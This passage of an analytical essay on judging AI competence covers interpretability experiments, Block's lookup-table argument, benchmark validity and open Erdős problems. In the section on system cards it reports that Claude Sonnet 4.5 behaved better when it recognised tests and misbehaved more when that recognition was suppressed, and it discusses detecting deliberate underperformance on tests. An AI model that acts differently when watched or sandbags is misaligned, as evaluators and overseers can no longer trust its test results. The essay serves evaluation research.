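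Larger models may represent a partial sum across many activations that also represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating the space of activations so that a pattern spread over many of them lines up with a few new coordinates. The experimenter then copies only those coordinates and rotates the result back. A computer searches for the rotation that makes the model best match the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes both kinds of copying in a general theory.

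### What researchers have found about arithmetic

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. It first memorised its training examples and later learned to solve new ones too. Its scores on new examples rose suddenly, but it had already been developing the general method for some time.

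In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the hypothesis about partial sums on GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then looked in each layer for the seven quantities in the table above, from the first number alone to the sum of all three.

Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had finished adding them. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypotheses for the other pairs, but was still only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues attribute the better fit to GPT-2 reading from left to right, which lets it use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second. The model seems to move gradually from separate numbers to a total, at different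 rates for different inputs.

The hypothesis that the activations hold the complete sum was 100% accurate in every layer. But it is uninformative, because it amounts only to the claim that the inputs determine the output through something in the model. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is specific enough that it could have failed.

Pîslar and colleagues also ask how to interpret a score of, say, 70%. The algorithm might describe the model correctly on most inputs, or it might be misleading throughout. To address this, they assign different inputs to different algorithms and report how many inputs the specific algorithms explain at a chosen level of accuracy. In a second task, on true-or-false logic, a single algorithm perfectly explained at most half of the 64 inputs in one comparison, while a combination explained 75%. Combinations should generally fit better, since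 the researchers use the results to choose which inputs go with which algorithm. A combination would be more convincing if a simple rule, such as one based on the size of the first number, predicted the assignment.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added two-digit numbers along parallel paths. One path estimated the total and another worked out the last digit. For 23 + 34, a model using this method might estimate a total from 52 to 61 and determine that the last digit is 7, which leaves only 57. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

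The explanation describes a correct method of addition, but the model uses a different one. The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts written for people, and learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors in training. Asking the model for its rule, as in the ConceptARC experiment, would mislead an evaluator here.

Whether the model "really adds" is the kind of question Grice left open. Estimating the sum's size and finding its last digit is a sound way to add if the estimate is close enough to leave only one candidate. An evaluator who knows the method can also predict where it might fail. For example, if the estimates become less precise for larger numbers, the model should start to give answers that are off by exactly ten, which the evaluator could check with ordinary questions.

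The same project studied how Claude invents facts. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, some internal features respond to unfamiliar names, and the model makes up an answer when the mechanism that should stop it fails. Such findings could help an evaluator distinguish a recalled fact from a lucky guess.

### Worked examples and confidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025) as evidence that written reasoning steps are a cause of the answer in larger models, but the study supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers gave two open-weight models problems from GSM8K, each once on its own and once after three examples with detailed solutions. They then copied internal activity from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed.

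They didn't copy the raw activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one recognisable thing.

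In the language model Pythia-2.8B, copying features from the run with worked examples consistently made the correct answer more probable. In one setting, copying just two features raised the answer's log-probability by about 3.2, a roughly 25-fold increase in probability. In Pythia-70M, which is 40 times smaller, copying gave no reliable benefit and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting with worked examples makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

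However, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. The experiment therefore compares two prompts. Unlike the tests that cut or corrupt the steps, it doesn't check whether a model's own reasoning causes its answer. Even after a 25-fold increase, the probability can still be tiny.

The features may not have carried any reasoning. Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues think this is because the useful information is widely distributed. But worked examples also show a model what format the answer should take, and copying that information would make a correct number more likely without helping the model solve the problem. An experimenter could test this by copying features from a run on a different problem. If the probability of the correct number rose just as much,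 the features would contain nothing about how to solve the original problem. The copying is also harder to interpret because the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each type of prompt, and the features of one need not correspond to those of the other.

Pythia-2.8B is small by current standards. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to larger models.

### Internal evidence in system cards

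Developers can run such experiments on their largest models, and some report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. They can use the experiments to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Changing the question can't settle this if the model recognises every version as a test, but an experimenter can try to suppress that recognition.

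In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal activity associated with this suspicion and suppressed it while the model took the tests. The system card reports that the model then mentioned the suspicion less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. So some of its good behaviour in those tests seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

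The inference depends on whether the suppressed activity has been labelled correctly. The features that respond to an artificial test scenario might also respond to a fraudulent email. Suppressing them could make the model less wary in general, so that it misbehaved more even if recognising tests had nothing to do with its earlier good behaviour. Any large disturbance might also degrade a model's behaviour, so experimenters need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

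The same method could help test competence. If a model deliberately does worse when it recognises a test, its score should rise when an experimenter suppresses that recognition. A rise would be strong evidence of a hidden ability, since a random disturbance is unlikely to make a model better at biology. If the score stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence that the model has no hidden ability, because the suppression might have been incomplete.

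### Several explanations of one network

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one account of what a model is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions that were small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits, or parts of the network, could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

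Several algorithms may fit a model's internal activity, and how much that matters depends on the claim. If five algorithms fit and all of them are ways of adding, the evaluator doesn't need to know which one the model uses to conclude that it adds. If one of the five follows a spurious cue, the internal evidence has not ruled out that the model relies on that cue.

An intervention can also produce the expected output through an unexpected mechanism. Chen and colleagues mention one group of researchers who warned that when an experimenter changes selected activations, the change in output may not come from the features the experimenter had in mind. Another group replied that this is normal when a model spreads information over many numbers, and that patching can still reveal real structure. The reply may be right in general, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular result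 is misleading.

Quigley and Maynard add that what a mechanism contributes now is separate from why the system has it. In their audit, an evaluator compares a system's success with the mechanism switched on and off. In both trials, the comparison gave evidence that the mechanism contributed to success, but it could not show whether training had kept the mechanism for that reason. That would require evidence from the system's history.

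### Mappings that do too much

Testing for causal abstraction requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate results. The rotation used to find a partial sum is one such mapping. Because it is linear, it can make only fairly simple rearrangements, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the partial sum itself, whether or not the network ever did. Another is roughly that the network can produce every possible output under some setting of its activations, which lets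 the mapping produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

They also showed this in practice, using flexible mappings and the task of completing sentences such as the one about Ann and Ben. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which had been trained but could not do the task.

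The same problem arises when a probe learns biology itself. Quigley and Maynard's useful rule is to count anything the evaluator supplies for interpreting a system's internal states as part of the measuring instrument. By that rule, the mapping in these experiments was doing the task, not the language model.

The proof does not apply if only linear mappings are allowed, but Sutter and colleagues point out that linear mappings would miss information that some networks appear to encode non-linearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. They did find that, as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests a partial remedy. An evaluator could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and count the match as evidence only if the trained model achieves it with a much simpler mapping.

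### Partial coverage and limited access

Most internal explanations cover only part of what a model does. Geiger and colleagues could match their algorithm to BERT only on subsets of the problems they tried, and excluded every problem that BERT got wrong. Chen and colleagues intervened at only one position in one layer. Anthropic's researchers say their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. An evaluator who has found a sound mechanism behind some answers still has to find out how often the model uses it.

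Outsiders usually can't do this work on the most capable models because it requires the weights, which many developers keep private. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that most research is therefore on small models and narrow tasks. When developers study their own models, other researchers may not be able to repeat the experiments. Readers then largely have to trust the company that sells the model, as with the claims about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

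There is even less evidence about agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The same book surveys research on five topics, including linguistic understanding and models' knowledge of themselves, and lists no studies that intervene on agents' internal activity while they interact with their surroundings. An agent also includes the software that calls the model, stores its notes and runs its tools, so even a full account of the model's activations would explain only part of the agent's success.

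## The argument that the causal route must be checked

Evidence from inside a model is incomplete, and outsiders often can't get it, so an evaluator needs a good reason to insist on it. The main reason is an argument with four steps:

1. A system is competent at a task only if its successes come from the relevant ability.
2. Any finite set of correct outputs could have come from something else.
3. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.
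4. So an evaluation has to examine the causal route to establish competence.

Two words in the argument are ambiguous. In step 2, "could" may mean that another source is logically possible, or that it is likely enough to worry about. In step 4, "examine" may mean studying the model's internal computation, or only varying the questions. Someone can accept the weaker reading of step 2 and still reject the stronger reading of step 4.

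### Whether reliable success is enough

Step 1 reflects how people use claims of competence. If a hospital hears that a system is competent in biology, it will expect good answers to questions that nobody has tested. The system's test success is a reason to expect them if it came from knowing biology, but not if it came from using the length of the options to choose answers, because doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

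The philosopher Ned Block gives another example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies each of the first grandmaster's moves onto the second board, and each of the second grandmaster's replies onto the first. He always scores one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws, however well his opponents play. But his score is no evidence that he is good at chess, because the grandmasters are really playing each other.

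Someone might object that Jones isn't reliable enough. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones has to choose his own moves and will probably lose. Similarly, the longest-option system fails when the options are equally long. If the evaluator's stated range includes these conditions, both fail within it, regardless of where their earlier successes came from. On this view, step 1 only requires wider testing.

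This is largely right if competence is a standing ability to succeed across a stated range of conditions. But the evaluator has to know which conditions to include. Someone who had seen only Jones's results would have no particular reason to test him against a single opponent, but would think of that test as soon as they learned how he chose his moves.

### Unfamiliar mechanisms

Step 1 would be false if "the relevant ability" meant the method people use. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them and enjoy their films, then learn that their minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent.

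In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mistake about language models, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". It means treating any substantial difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution doesn't generalise, even if the model does as well as people. On their view, a model with its own general algorithm for addition would be competent at addition, but one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not, because it couldn't add numbers missing from the table.

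They also warn against including the physical mechanism in the definition of a competence. If the definition of addition required neurons, it would follow logically that a model running on silicon cannot add, and experiments would be irrelevant.

So on their account the process must be general, and an evaluator can test much of that without examining the model's internals, by asking for new sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method, which estimates the total and works out the last digit separately, would count as adding if it worked throughout the stated range. Step 1 still holds, but it no longer requires any particular mechanism.

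Some claims about competence require more than correct answers. Harding and Sharadin allow an evaluator to define success partly by a model's internal states, for instance by requiring the model to represent a certain property of the input. This requirement seems unnecessary for the claim that a model can add, but more reasonable for the claim that a model keeps track of what other people believe, which is partly a claim about what the model represents.

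### Block's lookup table

Block also describes a machine that would pass far more tests than the longest-option system. It takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team that records every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. The team might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

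The machine only looks up recorded conversations and copies sentences from them. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine would give a sensible reply whatever the judge typed. If the judge changed a detail in a question, the reply would change accordingly, so input interventions could not expose the machine within the hour. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block's table includes every conversation of the permitted length, so Millière and Rathkopf's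 objection to the table of sums does not apply to it.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible hour-long conversations. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a smaller table, with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It would still take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Choi adds that no finite table could cover the infinitely many sums in arithmetic. A finite system that could answer all of them would have to calculate.

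Block responds that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. This is a good response, but it limits what we can conclude about evaluations from the machine. An evaluator wants to know what produced an actual system's answers, and no actual system contains a table of that size.

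Small tables are a more realistic worry. The answers to the 200-question biology quiz fit in 400 bits, or 50 bytes, since two bits are enough to pick one of four options. An evaluator can guard against memorisation by drawing questions from a large pool of possible ones. For example, the evaluator could pick 200 sums at random, each of two 20-digit numbers. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ such pairs, so even a table with a trillion entries would contain a given pair with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁸, which means that a system that gets these sums right is not looking them up.

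This inference uses one fact about the inside of the system, its limited storage. Choi defines a system as "knowing" a subject if it can answer more and more questions about the subject without the system's description getting longer. Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, divides a system's successful output by the information it has to store, so a huge table scores far below a compact program that gives the same answers.

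Block argues that anyone who adds a condition on internal processing to the definition of intelligence has accepted his view. This is a small concession for an evaluator, because it is much easier to put a rough upper limit on a model's size than to find out how the model works.

Even if huge tables are ruled out, a system could still rely on short rules. Block points out that most people in a long Turing test would get bored or misread sentences, so a machine that only had to match them might combine a fairly small table with a bag of tricks. He had in mind a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone wrote "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program had about 200 lines, and the longest-option rule needs far fewer. Step 2 is a practical worry about AI systems because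 many shortcuts are small enough for a system to learn.

### Whether varied tests leave any likely rivals

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. According to step 2, every set of correct outputs has some other possible source, but that source may differ from one set to the next. Step 3 requires a single source that would keep giving correct answers, whatever the evaluator asks next.

The longest-option rule explains most of the answers to the first biology quiz but fails on a second quiz with options of equal length. Someone could invent a more complicated rule that fits both, but a third quiz might rule it out. Simple rival rules therefore tend to fail a varied series of tests. The rival rules that survive tend to be complicated, which makes it less likely that training produced them.

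Remembering leaked answers and recognising tests are exceptions, because both are simple habits that can still survive many changes to the questions. Repeating one kind of test doesn't help much either, as the Bayesian example showed.

So step 3 is false as a general claim but can be true in a particular case. To exclude a rival with outputs alone, the evaluator has to find a question that the rival would answer differently from a competent system. If there is no such question, or nobody can think of one, more answers won't help, but evidence about the model's training or internal computation might.

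### Which inferences carry over

An evaluator who has excluded the likely rival explanations may still want to draw conclusions about unobserved cases. Reynolds calls this projection and asks when the evidence justifies it. The main difficulty is that two justified inferences do not always combine into a third.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers review drafts from an application that searches for its own documents, and they catch 99% of the invented citations. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts are nearly always sound, because the application could also miss an important case on 20% of requests. If it did, a fifth of the final memos would be defective even though both results are correct. Neither study would detect the missing cases, since the first test didn't require any searching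 and the lawyers were checking only for invented citations.

Something similar has happened with real products. Reynolds reports that sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then tested tools from two of these companies and found that each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the system, the cases, the conditions, the measured outcome and the period at the point where two studies are supposed to meet. If any of these differ, the argument needs further evidence to connect them. Even if they all match, the combined prediction can fail:

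P(final defect | score) = Σ P(final defect | draft, score) × P(draft | score)

The sum runs over the possible states of the draft, such as defective or sound. A study of lawyers' reviews usually gives only P(final defect | draft), averaged over systems with different benchmark scores. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of invented citations but only 40% of omitted cases. If 90% of a low-scoring system's defects are invented citations and the rest are omitted cases, reviewers catch about 90% of its defects. If 80% of a high-scoring system's defects are omitted cases and the rest are invented citations, they catch only 51%. The average would then overstate how much review helps the high-scoring system.

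These examples count against the stronger reading of step 4. They lack evidence about other cases and conditions, which can be gathered without looking inside a model. Reynolds describes a hypothetical study in which a law firm will accept defects in at most 3% of final memos. The firm tests an application on 200 of its own requests about termination clauses and finds one defective memo after review. The upper 95% confidence bound is 2.35%, so the result supports this use. On 200 requests about notice periods, the firm finds 18 defective memos, which rules out that use.

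The firm's results do not show that the model is good at legal reasoning in general, but the firm doesn't need to know that to make its decision. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because direct evidence about the intended use takes the place of an inference from the benchmark.

Internal evidence also has to generalize. If researchers find a sound mechanism in a model on selected prompts, they have shown only that it operates in that system under those conditions. The same mechanism may not operate in a product with a search tool and different instructions.

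### Treating equal outputs as equal ability

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis 2026) defends a claim close to step 3. It argues that every benchmark depends on a theory of the capability it is supposed to measure, even if nobody has stated that theory. If researchers treat equal outputs as equal capability, they will build systems that do well on the benchmark, and success on the benchmark will gradually become what they mean by the capability. This differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less accurate when people aim at it, because the meaning of the capability changes as well.

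His remedy is for the evaluator to first state the capability being claimed, identify the theory behind it, and work out what that theory requires of the system and its surroundings. The evaluator then checks whether the proposed benchmark can distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one without it. The benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism can pass, or if it cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism.

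Kalaitzidis applies this argument to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously. They suggest comparing the number of trials a system needs to learn a new task with the number people need, and measuring how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures through ordinary statistical optimisation. The proposal invokes cybernetics, according to which learning requires continual correction by feedback from the environment, but neither measure shows whether a system learns this way. He suggests interrupting the feedback to see whether learning suffers.

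That experiment is useful because it changes the system's connection to its surroundings and lets the evaluator observe the result in the system's behaviour. His general standard is harder to accept. If step 2 is right, something without the required mechanism could pass almost any benchmark, so few if any benchmarks would be valid under a strict reading of the standard.

The argument also risks mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing an ability because it comes from an unfamiliar mechanism. A system that learned a language from as little exposure as a child needs would have a remarkable ability, even if no existing theory of learning described how it did so. Kalaitzidis can fairly reply that the proposal itself invoked those theories. If developers claim that a system learns through a particular mechanism, outputs that other mechanisms could produce equally well do not support the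 claim.

Kalaitzidis says he would reject his approach if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as criteria derived from mechanisms. His paper audits one proposal without making this comparison, so it doesn't yet show that attention to mechanisms improves prediction. His condition for rejecting the approach also makes behaviour the final test of whether mechanisms matter to an evaluation.

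### The comparison with human examinations

Examiners license doctors and drivers without looking at their brains. If an evaluation must inspect an AI system's internal computation to establish its competence, then human examinations seem unable to establish competence either.

One reply is that examiners already know a lot about people. Few candidates could memorise the answers to a hundred thousand questions, and someone who can multiply several pairs of three-digit numbers can almost certainly multiply others. Examiners also control part of the causal route by seating candidates apart, taking away their phones and asking them to show their working. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychological experiments on people depend on similar background assumptions, and that we have no reason to assume they hold for language models.

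They give examples in which the assumptions led researchers to underestimate models. In one study, people did better than language models at judging the grammar of sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

In another case, models did well on letter-pattern puzzles but worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. An examiner testing people on the same puzzles would have less reason to worry about counting, because people can look back at the printed alphabet.

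Tests designed for people can mislead in other ways. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that gave language models psychological questionnaires and compared their scores with their behaviour in corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the models' ranking by questionnaire score was the reverse of their ranking by behaviour.

However, examiners learned how people fail mostly from long experience of people, including how those who passed went on to perform, and not from studying brains. Evaluators could gain similar experience of AI systems, though these change much faster than people. Reynolds describes a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of models' scores on four benchmarks. A single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Someone who had learned from the earlier models to predict one score from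 another might well have made worse predictions about the later ones.

Another difficulty for step 4 is that researchers check their claims about mechanisms against behaviour. In the addition experiments, for instance, they inferred what the activations held from how the model's answers changed, and several mechanisms may fit such results. A defender of step 4 can reply that these experiments reveal behaviour that no examiner could observe just by asking questions. This is a good reason to use internal evidence alongside ordinary tests, but it doesn't show that every evaluation needs such evidence.

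### Problems that nobody had solved

A system cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has found. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and some of the first open mathematical problems that AI systems solved were his, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from a list of 652 still open in August 2026.

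Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems. To solve a problem, a system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

An accepted proof removes some rival explanations and leaves others.

| Rival explanation | What happens to it |
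|---|---|
| The system recalled a leaked solution | Removed if no solution existed when its training data ended |
| It guessed, or followed a cue in the answer options | Removed, because there are no options and a lucky guess that a conjecture is true is not a proof |
| It persuaded a lenient marker with plausible text | Removed, because Lean checks each step |
| It proved an easier statement, because the Lean version doesn't match the original problem | Remains until mathematicians compare the two |
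| It exploited a fault in the checking software | Remains until someone inspects the submission |
| It adapted a published proof of a similar result | Remains, though mathematicians do this too |

The first row depends on evidence about training. According to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of these solutions. So even here, the argument against memorisation relies on the model's training history, which is part of the causal route, as well as on its outputs. It doesn't require any knowledge of the model's internal computation.

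This protection is temporary, because later models may have the solutions in their training data. It is also incomplete, because the list's compilers might have overlooked an old solution to one of the problems, and a system with web access could find a solution posted after its training ended.

Block's explanation of the lookup table is also hard to apply to these proofs. He said that the machine's intelligence belonged to its programmers, who had thought of every reply in advance, but nobody had these proofs to put in a table. Block notes that such a table could logically arise without any programmers, but this is far too improbable to worry an evaluator. If the Lean statements are right and the system did not tamper with the checker, the two proofs are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes solve an open mathematical problem.

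The two successes are much weaker evidence of a standing ability to solve such problems. Even if the 68 problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%. Bloom did not choose them at random, so that range may not apply to the other 584 problems on the list. The 66 failures don't show that the system is bad at mathematics, since mathematicians had not solved those problems and the system had only one attempt at each, on a fixed budget.

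The proofs also do not show how the system found them. It may have had a new idea or tried very many variations on familiar ones. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some attempts, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. These could help mathematicians investigate, although written reasoning can omit what mattered. The method is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the system found it. A correct answer of C to question 14 of the biology quiz is different, because the letter contains none of the biology that makes it correct.
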